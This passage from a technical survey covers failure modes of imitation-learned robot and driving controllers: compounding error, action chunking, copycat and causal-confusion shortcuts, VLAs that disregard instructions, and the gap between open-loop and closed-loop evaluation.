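Both analyses count any difference from the demonstrator's action as a mistake. That works for a game with a few buttons, but it also counts steering 12.001 degrees instead of 12 as a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a model can learn a smooth curve very accurately from examples and still almost never give exactly the right value. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is then about 1, which makes the old bounds useless. The analysis has to consider the size of each error and whether it grows.

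Deviations can grow quickly. If a deviation grows by 10% a step, 1 centimetre becomes 2.6 centimetres after ten steps and 117 centimetres after 50. At ten actions a second, 50 steps take five seconds.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows why a model might fail to stop this. Let $x_t$ be the machine's deviation from the right path at step $t$ and $u_t$ its correction. The machine follows one of two rules:

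$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad x_{t+1} = -1.1\,x_t + u_t$$

A perfect demonstrator stays at $x = 0$ and never corrects anything, so the recordings look the same under both rules. Near zero, any smooth model without memory behaves roughly like $u = kx$ for some number $k$. With $k = -1.1$, the model removes any deviation in one step under the first rule but multiplies it by 2.2 at every step under the second. With $k = 0$, a deviation grows by 10% a step under either rule, and no other value of $k$ does better than this under both.

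In this example the machine drifts even without the model's help. The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues is more surprising because it covers stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially, like the rocking of a ball in a bowl. It concerns simple models, meaning ones that respond smoothly to the current situation, have no memory, and add either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. For some stable systems with smooth, predictable demonstrators, whatever training method produced the simple model,

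$$\text{error in use} \;\ge\; C\,\min\{\,1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n,\; c\,\}$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is, up to a constant, the copying error a good method can reach on the demonstrator's own situations with $n$ recorded runs. $C$ and $c$ don't depend on $T$ or $n$. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 131 after 100 steps. Growth stops at a ceiling, partly because the penalty for each step is limited.

The model's own corrections make the errors grow. The proof uses two systems that need different corrections, and their demonstrations give the model no way to tell them apart. With the proof's one adjustable number set to 0.4, a disturbance in either system eventually shrinks by about 10% or more a step if nothing corrects it. But any linear model that matches the demonstrations makes the disturbance grow by at least 10% a step in one of the two systems.

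The result is worse for unstable systems, where the error can double at every step. No method that learns only from recorded data avoids this in the worst case, even if its model has memory and uses randomness. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.001 reaches the maximum after about ten steps. The proof requires systems with enough dimensions, but the number required grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Another theorem shows that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth, even in unstable systems, if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path.

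Simchowitz and colleagues then trained models on their difficult stable system. As training went on, the models' copying error on held-out demonstrations fell, but they controlled the system less well. Random actions did worse at first but eventually did better than every learned model, because the system kept settling by itself.

All of these impossibility results assume that the machine's response to the learner's actions is unknown. A developer who knew it could in principle consider only models that keep the machine stable. The assumption seems too pessimistic for lane keeping, because carmakers know fairly well how their cars respond to steering, but it fits a gripper handling unfamiliar objects better.

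### What escapes the exponential bound

A model can avoid the exponential growth in these stable examples by giving up any one of the properties that made it simple. In the two-rule example, a model that keeps track of time can alternate between $u = -1.1x$ and $u = 1.1x$. One of these always cancels the deviation exactly, so at worst the deviation grows 2.2-fold for one step and then disappears.

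A model can also choose between the two corrections at random. After ten steps, the chance that it has not yet chosen the right one is 1 in 1,024, although in that case the deviation has grown more than 2,600-fold. Diffusion models, which build actions from random noise much as flow matching does, can represent such a random choice. These results suggest that diffusion models may help even when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent, not only when people do the task in different ways. In the experiment on the difficult stable system, a diffusion model did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and better still when it committed to four or eight actions at a time.

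That last technique is called action chunking. The model predicts the next $k$ actions from a single observation, and the machine carries out some or all of them before the model uses a new observation. Nearly every large robot model since 2023 works this way.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the machine is stable by itself and the chunks are long enough, action chunking keeps the error in use to at most a constant times the copying error, however long the task. The proof also requires that the actions in each chunk would keep the machine stable if it responded as the model implicitly predicts, but that prediction need not be accurate.

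Suppose every new observation leads to a bad correction that doubles the deviation, while the machine's own stability shrinks the deviation by 10% a step. A model that corrects at every step multiplies the deviation by $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ per step. If it corrects only at every eighth step, the factor over the whole chunk is $2 \times 0.9^8$, or about 0.86, so the deviation shrinks. Seven steps is the shortest chunk that shrinks the deviation in this example. The length needed depends on how stable the machine is, and much longer chunks bring little further benefit.

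Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller drives the gripper to the position the model outputs. Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated task from the Robomimic benchmark. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, while the number of actions the model had learned to predict mattered much less. Chunking doesn't solve the problem for an unstable machine, for which they recommend adding noise while the demonstrator acts. Chunking also delays reactions. A car executing a one-second chunk at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres before it can respond to anything new.

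### Why chunking works in practice

Chunking may have benefits besides limiting compounding error. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) tries to separate them using diffusion models on simulated and real robots. Its most revealing comparison is with a "delayed" model, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. The delayed model makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so it should gain little if chunking helps mainly by reducing the number of decisions.

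| Simulated test | One action at a time | Chunks | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

On LIBERO, the delayed model did about as well as chunking or better. Lazzati and colleagues explain this by noting that errors have had less time to build up in an older observation, so it looks more like the recordings. They prove that, for predictable machines with smooth responses, an ordinary model's error can grow like $2^T$ in the worst case. With either chunks or a delay of $k$ steps, it grows no faster than $(k+1)^{T/k}$, provided the model predicts the demonstrator's actions well that far ahead. For $T = 50$ and $k = 10$, those factors are about $10^{15}$ and 161,000, and even the smaller one is far too large to give a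 useful guarantee.

Older observations also help predict how people act. On LIBERO, an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current one did. In one task, people opening a drawer paused for several steps at the handle, perhaps to make sure of their grip. The scene barely changes during the pause, so a model that uses only the current image can't tell whether the pause has just begun or is about to end, and it may move too early. A model that uses an older image can learn when to start pulling.

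Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how strong such habits were on a task and how much chunking helped, although the two should rise together if habits were the whole explanation. On several tasks, chunking raised success substantially even though the current observation predicted the demonstrator's actions about equally well. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from reducing compounding error, although success rates don't directly measure how errors grow.

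On Robomimic, the delayed model did worse than the chunked one. A chunked model learns to predict each action from many different delays, and the team suggests that this works like averaging several models. When they ran the same chunked model with a randomly chosen delay at each step, it succeeded in 71.8% of Tool Hang runs, close to the 75.2% with ordinary chunks.

### How often the worst case occurs

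The lower bounds prove that certain difficult systems exist, but not that they are common. In the experiments by Foster and colleagues, the cloned walker's performance gap didn't grow with the length of the run, even though its actions were continuous. Lazzati and colleagues note that if an arm goes almost exactly where the model sends it, the worst-case growth falls from exponential to about $T^2$, or $T^2/k$ with chunks. Their chunked model completed 98% of runs on LIBERO-Object, another part of the benchmark. Even without chunks, it completed more than two-thirds of runs on LIBERO-90, which would be hard to explain if its errors had doubled at every step.

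Simchowitz and colleagues leave open exactly when richer models prevent errors from growing exponentially. Their experiment also shows that a falling error on recorded data isn't enough to tell whether a particular controller avoids this growth, so the controller has to be tested in closed loop.

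## Why does the model act on the wrong cues?

A cloned model's error on recorded data can fall because the model is getting better at using the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One model learns from images of the windscreen and dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings well. On the road, the second model brakes for pedestrians. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only if the model brakes, so the model never starts braking.

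Causal confusion is learning to act on something that accompanied the demonstrator's action but did not cause it. "Shortcut" is a broader term for any cue irrelevant to the task that a model relies on because the cue predicted the right action in the training data. Most shortcuts arise by accident, but someone who can alter the data may plant one.

Covering part of the image helps because training strengthens the influence of whatever predicts the recorded action, even an input the model doesn't need. The effect of an action often predicts it better than its cause does. A pedestrian may be small or half hidden, while the brake light is always in the same place in the image. If a driver brakes for three seconds and the log holds ten frames a second, the light is on in about 29 of the 30 frames. It is off only in the first, when the decision to brake matters most. Held-out recordings don't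 expose the problem because the light predicts braking just as reliably there.

De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs of cloned controllers for two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, where it appeared as a small number on the screen. They compared these with models that had the same architecture and demonstrations but not the extra input. All the models reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the comparison models approached the demonstrator's score, while the models with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the score in play.

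The cue in these experiments was artificial, and so were the demonstrations. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues point to earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who trained models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better but drove worse:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
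| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The counts of interventions and collisions varied widely, but all three driving measures point the same way.

### Repeating the last action

Past positions are a risky input because they show what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing it. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second. A rule that always repeats the previous action would match the driver in 599 of the 600 frames (99.8%), missing only the one where the light turns green, but a car following that rule would never leave the junction.

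Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when a demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the model can work out the previous action from its inputs. Two consecutive images may be enough to do so.

To look for it, they cloned controllers for six simulated robots and trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. For the simulated humanoid, the mean squared prediction error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.69 for the demonstrator. Clones with more predictable actions tended to perform worse. Some clones for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, never started moving from rest.

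In a closely related failure, called the inertia problem, a car stops and then stays stopped. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, trace it to a 2019 study by Codevilla and colleagues of driving models that receive the car's speed as an input. In nearly every recorded frame with a speed of zero, the driver stays stopped for at least another moment, so a model can learn that zero speed means "don't move". Once the model stops at a red light, staying still keeps its speed at zero, so it may remain there after the light changes.

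In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) treat the two names as synonyms and describe the opposite danger. A pedestrian steps out in front of a moving car, and the model repeats its last action, so the car brakes late or not at all. They stress that the error is low on held-out data as well as on the training data, so this isn't overfitting. Giving the model only the current image doesn't always solve the problem, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving.

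### Tests for planners and forecasters

The same habit can inflate the scores of driving planners. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) note in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* that a simple network that uses the car's own motion can outscore much more complex driving models. They add that researchers usually test remedies on the original recordings, where the future depends heavily on the past.

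One test uses scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. It keeps the first second of movement but gives the planner new destinations, which may require it to turn, change lane or go straight on. A planner that only extends its earlier path will miss many of these destinations. A planner trained by both imitation and trial and error did clearly better than one trained by imitation alone.

A comparable test for forecasting models removes road users who shouldn't matter. A parked car that a cyclist can't see doesn't influence her path, so if deleting it changes the forecast, the model was using the car as a cue. Zhou and colleagues describe a Waymo benchmark that removes some road users at random. Random removal is harder to interpret, because the deleted vehicle may be the one the cyclist was braking for, and then the forecast should change. Someone therefore has to judge first which road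 users matter in each scene. Ordinary accuracy scores can't replace this test, because the held-out recordings also contain the irrelevant cars.

### Datasets assembled from separate collections

Robot arms are easier to study in detail because an experimenter can rearrange the scene. Their misleading cues often come from how people assembled the dataset. Suppose one laboratory recorded only cups, with the camera on the left, and another recorded only spoons, with the camera on the right. A model trained on both can tell from the viewpoint which object to pick up, so it can match the actions in every recording without using the instruction.

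Xing and colleagues, who described how fragmented Open X-Embodiment is, also worked out how strong such a link can be. Let $u$ stand for what should determine the action, such as the object's position and the instruction, and $v$ for what shouldn't, such as the viewpoint and background. They measure the link by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if $v$ reveals nothing about $u$ and 1 if each fully determines the other. For two equally large collections with no values of $u$ or $v$ in common,

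$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures variety in bits. Two equally likely options have an entropy of one bit, and eight have an entropy of three bits. $C$ adds up the variety of $u$ and $v$ inside each collection.

The viewpoint identifies which of the two collections a scene came from, which gives one bit of information about the task. The formula assumes that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each collection, so the viewpoint gives no further information. The total entropy of $u$ is one bit plus the average of $H(u_1)$ and $H(u_2)$, and the same goes for $v$. Normalised mutual information is twice the shared information divided by the sum of the two total entropies, so it equals $2/(2 + C/2) = 4/(C+4)$, where $C$ is the sum of the four within-collection entropies.

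If each laboratory has one task and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has two equally likely tasks and two viewpoints, $C$ is 4 and the link falls to 0.5. With eight tasks and eight viewpoints per laboratory, $C$ is 12 and the link is 0.25.

The viewpoint still reveals one full bit about the task in all three cases. Added variety makes that bit a smaller share of the total, but removing it requires overlap between the collections. If both laboratories used the same viewpoints in the same proportions, the viewpoint would reveal nothing about the task. The proportions matter because if 99% of the cup recordings came from the left and 99% of the spoon recordings from the right, the viewpoint would still nearly always reveal the task, even with both viewpoints in both collections.

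Xing and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts in three general-purpose robot models trained on Open X-Embodiment. In a simulator, they told the models to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the smaller datasets in the collection. All three consistently went to pick up a coke can instead, a task found only in another of those datasets. This was probably because the scene resembled that other dataset, and the models relied on the resemblance more than on the instruction. The study doesn't establish which features of the image were responsible.

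Controlled experiments on LIBERO give stronger evidence. The team built training sets from two groups of demonstrations, each with its own camera angles and object positions, and then tested the models with the pairings swapped. They used three models, including a version of π0 that had already learned from large robot datasets. When there was little variety within each group or a large gap between the groups, the models followed the viewpoint and never succeeded. More variety or a smaller gap generally made the models rely less on viewpoint and allowed some successes. One exception was a model without language input, which gained nothing from additional object positions.

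More varied training data can also make the problem worse. Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own, so that each viewpoint identified a single task. The success rate of one VLA on the swapped pairings fell to zero. On a real robot arm, π0 succeeded in 20% of swapped tests, and in 75% after the team added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints.

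### Do VLAs use the written instruction?

A VLA that goes for a coke can when told to move a spoon may barely be using the instruction. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) came to suspect this in *LIBERO-Plus* after rewording the instructions on the LIBERO benchmark, for example by calling a plate a flat surface used for holding food. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA, fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. The model may understand paraphrases, or the words may have little effect on what it does.

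They therefore removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one set of tasks, which differ in the object to pick up. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In most of these runs, the robot carried on with the original task. For instance, it picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran similar tests on three models. The new instructions in the last two columns were all feasible in the scene:

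| Model | Usual instruction: success | No instruction: success | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Success without an instruction doesn't prove that a model ignores instructions, because in many LIBERO scenes the image is enough to identify the training task. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene is always the same and only the words distinguish the tasks, no model succeeded more than 10.2% of the time without an instruction. The last column is stronger evidence, because there the robots completed the old task instead of the new one. Unfamiliar objects and other difficulties could explain why they failed at some new tasks, but not why they completed the old one. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object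 from the scene in one group of tests, the average rate at which the robots touched the requested object rose from 39% to 64%.

π0 is a puzzle in this table. It usually fails without an instruction, so the words must affect what it does, yet it seldom does what a new instruction asks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, offer an explanation from tests of six VLAs in November 2026. They recorded where the gripper first closed after they changed the requested object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the place that belonged to the scene's old task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to the place where the newly requested object had been during training. The three π models do use the instruction, then, but largely to recall a location.

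When researchers moved the requested object without changing the instruction, five of the six models almost always reached for the object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. The parts of π0.5's network that process the object's name responded to the object's new position, so the model had located the object even though it usually reached elsewhere.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the action. One runs through the image, where the name helps the model locate the object, and the other runs directly from the words to the action. Excluding ambiguous successes, the unmodified π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200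 runs with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so a benchmark with familiar scenes can't show which one the model relies on.

Other recent results are mixed. *LangForce* (January 2026) introduces a training method meant to make the model use the instruction, and reports better results on LIBERO-Goal. Part of the evidence is indirect, namely that the trained model is less able to guess the instruction from the image alone. In *RoboFollow* (September 2026), a benchmark for instruction following, VLAs and world-action models still did much worse after minimal changes to the scene or the wording.

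*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Guo and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra first among 43 robot controllers, with a success rate of 22.5% on simulated tasks. The paper also reports that the model reached 99.6% on a LIBERO-Plus task after operator corrections. Neither result separately measures the model's use of instructions, because the ranking reflects overall performance and the LIBERO-Plus test varied the camera angle and the robot's starting pose but not the instruction.

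### When a correction module becomes a clone

Guo and colleagues found another misleading input while trying to correct a large robot model without retraining it. An operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and a small added module learns from these takeovers how to adjust the base model's actions. If the base model's action would move the gripper 5 millimetres to the right and the operator moves it 2 millimetres to the left, the module should learn a correction of 7 millimetres to the left.

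It seems natural to give the module the base model's action as an input. Write $a_b$ for that action, $a_h$ for the operator's, $o$ for the images and robot state, and $\Delta$ for the module's correction. The module's error is then

$$\Delta(a_b,o) - (a_h-a_b) \;=\; \bigl(a_b+\Delta(a_b,o)\bigr)-a_h$$

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that tries to copy the operator's whole action. Each module therefore corresponds to exactly one such policy with the same error, and the best module corresponds to the best policy. In the example, the module can subtract the 5 millimetres it received as an input, but it must still work out the operator's 2 millimetres from the images. It has to learn the entire task from a few corrections, in the same situations where a much larger model failed.

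Guo and colleagues conclude that no amount of data removes this shortcut. The equation does hold for every example, but with enough examples the clone might still become good at the task. The theorem also concerns modules that can represent any function, so it doesn't fully explain why leaving out the base action helps. For a fixed instruction, such a module could often calculate the base action from the images and cancel it anyway. A small module would struggle to do that, but could easily subtract the base action if it were given as an input.

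In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base model succeeded in 57.5% of runs. Adding a module that received the base model's action lowered the success rate to 40.0%. When the module instead received only the size of the base model's step, the success rate rose to 95.0%. The number of trials was small, but the difference is large.

### Causal confusion or distribution shift?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reject the causal explanation of copycat failures and blame distribution shift, made worse because the model's actions feed back into its inputs. A confounder, in the relevant statistical sense, is a common cause that the analyst cannot observe. In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the previous action was one of the inputs, so nothing was hidden. Given unlimited data from every kind of situation and a flexible enough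 model, behaviour cloning would learn the right rule.

In the brake light example, the first frame of each braking episode shows a driver braking while the light is off, so the recordings contain evidence against the shortcut. Such frames are rare, and a model can get them wrong while keeping its average error low. When the model drives, these mistakes compound. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on common benchmarks, which they consider too easy to reveal the problem.

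This is a convincing account of the copycat and inertia problems. It also applies to fragmented datasets, but for them covering "every kind of situation" matters more than the amount of data. Another million recordings from the same two laboratories would never show a cup from the right. The correction module fits neither description well, because the base action is part of the quantity the module has to predict.

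Spencer and colleagues accept that hidden causes are different. If a driver pulled over for a siren that the recorder missed, a model trained on the recording can fail even with unlimited data. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore uses the term "causal confusion" only for misleading inputs that the model can observe, and treats hidden causes as a separate problem.

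*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) illustrates the second problem with a single choice of route, so errors cannot compound. Under the training conditions, two models affected by a hidden cause scored 0.721 and 0.688, while the demonstrator scored 0.750. Differences that small are easy to mistake for noise. If the hidden cause becomes more or less common once the models are in use, the action probabilities they learned are wrong, and weighting the recordings differently cannot correct them.

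## How well can its behaviour be predicted before use?

Misleading cues and missing information may barely change a model's error on recordings, so developers need other evidence of how it will behave. They can test the model in a simulator or laboratory and count its failures, or they can analyse the network itself. Both approaches have exposed real faults, but neither can yet reliably predict how a large model will behave.

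### Why driving models fail simple turns

In the *LaWanle* study, leading models planned 86 to 95% of turns successfully on NAVSIM but completed only 36% on average in closed loop. The study also looked for the cause. Gao and colleagues collected 269 left and right turns of about 90 degrees, 99 from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim and 113 from Odyssey. A model failed a turn if it left the road, caused a collision, stalled, missed the turn or never reached the junction. Running a red light didn't count as a failure.

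The NAVSIM turns were easier for reasons that have little to do with driving skill. In about half of the 2,406 samples, the car was already turning when the plan began, and the models almost always continued the turn. The turn command gave the right direction in 97% of samples, because NAVSIM derives it from what the driver did next. The ordinary NAVSIM score also barely penalises a model that plans to go straight on at the start of a turn, since the car rarely leaves the road during the four-second plan.

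In the simulators, leaving the road accounted for 38 to 48% of failed turns, and collisions with other vehicles for only about a tenth. Most of the models could drive straight. WA-JEPA, DrivoR and a model called garage passed 33 to 41% of turns on Odyssey, but roughly 90% of equally long stretches of straight road. Five models, including one that the team trained itself, did better on the simulator where their developers had trained them or reported results. They passed 64% of turns there on average, and 36% on the other two.

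On HUGSIM, each model drove every turn from eight slightly different starts. The car was moved half a metre sideways, rotated by 3 degrees, released further back or given a speed that differed by 1 metre per second. The models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23 to 41% of turns, except AutoVLA, which did so on 69%.

Behaviour on the approach to the junction was a poor predictor of failure. Ten metres before the junction, four in five starts had a heading within 2 degrees of the starts that passed the same turn, but two in five of these later failed. The successful and failed drives diverged only inside the junction.

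To find the cause, the team changed the car's heading or position at the junction entrance on turns that a model had passed. Rotating the car by 4 degrees made garage fail 3 of 17 turns, the team's own model 5 of 27 and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. Garage and the team's model failed only when the car pointed towards the inside of the turn, while WA-JEPA failed only when the car pointed towards the outside. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused 1 failure in 176 runs.

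A second experiment used turns that the models had failed. The team rotated each plan by the angle between the car's heading and the human driver's path before the simulator carried it out. The median correction was only 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey.

| Failed turns rescued | garage, AlpaSim | Team's model, AlpaSim | Three models, Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan rotated to correct the heading | 7 of 10 | 9 of 19 | 20 of 42 |
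| Same angle, random direction | 0 of 10 | 2 of 19 | 1 of 42 |

The second row shows that not just any small disturbance would have helped. A car in normal use has no human path to compare itself with, so the correction can help diagnose the failure but can't prevent it on the road. It also doesn't explain why the models correct their heading too little inside a junction when they usually steer back on a straight road. Behaviour is hard to predict because a few degrees decide the outcome, so a pass from one start is weak evidence about the next start at the same junction.

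### When open-loop scores predict driving

An open-loop score can still be useful, depending on what it measures and which models it compares. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. For the eight models with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means that both tests rank the models identically. Plain distance from the recorded path was a much worse predictor, with a correlation of −0.36 across seven models. A perfect predictor would reach −1, because a smaller distance is better. With only seven models, a correlation of −0.36 could easily be chance.

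The correlation of 0.90 is also based on only eight models, and a standard approximation puts its 95% interval at roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The eight include UniAD, from 2023, and much stronger recent models. A test can distinguish UniAD from the recent models without helping much to choose between two current ones. SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2, for instance, were 0.4 points apart on NAVSIM but 22 points apart on Bench2Drive. SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it drove cautiously, and Bench2Drive penalises slow driving.

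The choice of closed-loop test matters too. Gao and colleagues report scores on the second version of NAVSIM for four of the released models, and those four rank in exactly the reverse order on AlpaSim's turns. However, the differences between the lowest three on AlpaSim are within the margin of error, and garage, which came first there, had an advantage because its developers had already used that simulator.

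Within a single family of models, the relationship can be much closer. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from the robotaxi company Waymo, covers 84 forecasting models of one design, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. They learned from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The team then adapted models from this series to follow a route and let them drive for 30 seconds at a time in simulation. The number of failed scenarios, $\eta$, fell with the amount of computation $C$ used in training, roughly as

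$$\eta(C) = a\,C^{-b} + K$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to the results, and $K$ is the number of failures that, according to the fit, would remain however much computation the developers used. Open-loop error fell along a similar curve, so it was a good predictor of closed-loop driving. The Waymo team suggests that earlier studies found a weaker link because they compared models that differed in many ways at once.

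Parts of the test design favour this result. The team first adjusted each model to be about equally assertive, which removes the kind of difference that separated SafeDrive from SparseDriveV2. They also counted a run as failed if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the closed-loop score partly measures imitation.

Other studies of scale found that the two measures can diverge. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), the error of the planned path kept falling as the training set grew, but closed-loop driving did not keep improving. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the closed-loop performance of the cloned models had nearly levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

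A company with a model already on the road only has to judge whether an update is better than the current version. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, tested this with two planners and seven successive batches of nuPlan recordings. For one planner, PlanTF, they trained 12 series of updates using different methods and orders. They applied two simple release checks, each of which approved the final model if its average path error was lower than the original's. Each check approved 6 of the 12, and every approved model had a lower closed-loop score than the original. In one case, the error over eight seconds fell by 1.5 metres while the closed-loop score fell from 0.53 to 0.45.

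The evidence about individual updates is weaker than these counts suggest, because the main comparison used only 56 scenarios. The two checks approved seven different models in total, and only three were clearly worse than the original. The original was also a model the team had trained, not a commercial product. Open-loop error was still somewhat informative, since it ranked the 12 final models in much the same order as closed-loop driving did and revealed four updates of the other planner that had gone badly wrong. A stricter check, which required a statistically clear improvement in path error, approved two PlanTF updates, and a similar check based on NAVSIM's scoring approved none.

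An update can change the results of many individual scenarios while changing the overall pass rate much less. In the main series of tests, a PlanTF update changed the result, from pass to fail or the reverse, in an average of 26 to 29% of the scenarios outside the batch the model had just learned. The overall pass rate in those scenarios changed by no more than 6 percentage points. Some of this switching happens even without new data, since two models trained in the same way with different random seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. A tester therefore can't assume that a new version will handle a particular junction as the old one did.

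Recordings of ordinary driving also contain few emergencies. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used image editing to add hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a collapsed road surface, to 3,181 real scenes. Seven models planned paths that entered the hazard area in 78 to 92% of cases. The test was open-loop, so a car might still have braked a moment later, and edited images may mislead a model in ways that real hazards would not. Even so, such high rates suggest that good scores on ordinary scenes are weak evidence of how a model will handle rare ones.

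### Robot arms and the starting position

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that six leading models for robot arms scored within 1.6 percentage points of one another on the standard LIBERO tasks. Changing conditions such as the camera, lighting and layout widened the spread to 14.6 points, and rewording the instructions widened it to 31.1.

These are closed-loop tests, but the runs start almost exactly where the demonstrations did. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the objects and altered the tasks, and success rates fell sharply for models that had scored above 90% on the standard version. When the objects in LIBERO-Goal were moved, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. In one test, the team removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

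Moving an object may also put it somewhere the arm can't easily reach, and a failure there would reveal little about the model. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (November 2026), Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues used LIBERO-Object, where the object to pick up never moves in six of the ten tasks and moves by at most 1.9 centimetres in the others. They shifted it by 4 to 12 centimetres and, to avoid placements that were hard to reach, kept only those where a separate model, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75% of the time. That left 27 of 50 combinations of task and placement.

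| Model | Standard starts, 10 actions | Other placements, 10 actions | Other placements, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% | 40.2% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 98.5% | 61.0% | 16.4% |
| SmolVLA | 94.3% | 36.9% | 13.3% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| π0 | 87.3% | 12.9% | 8.6% |

π0.5 and X-VLA look equally good on the standard starts but are 67 points apart at the other placements. The last two columns differ only in how many actions the robot carried out before the model received a new observation. The default was 30 for X-VLA and 50 for the rest. For π0.5, this one setting accounts for a difference of 49 points, although the network is the same.

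Further training can make this worse without affecting the standard score. After Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on one task, it still succeeded from every standard start, but its success rate at the other placements fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

The wording of the instruction had a similarly uneven effect. Adding two neutral words cut the success of SmolVLA by 32 points and that of SmolVLA-LP, a version with further training on LIBERO-Plus, by 76. With two randomly chosen ordinary words, the success of the other six models tested changed by at most 4.5 points on average. In a scene shared by ten familiar tasks, the two SmolVLA models usually did whichever task the instruction named, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

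This sensitivity can distort comparisons. LIBERO-Plus adds technical text such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to about 85% of its instructions. On one set of tasks, π0 scored 36.5 points higher than SmolVLA-LP with that text and 12.4 points lower without it.

All these results come from simulation. In a comparison with real robots, success at the other placements predicted the ranking of models about as well as the standard score did. The new test exposes a weakness, but there is no evidence yet that it better predicts which model will work best in practice.

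### What GPT-6 Astra's result shows

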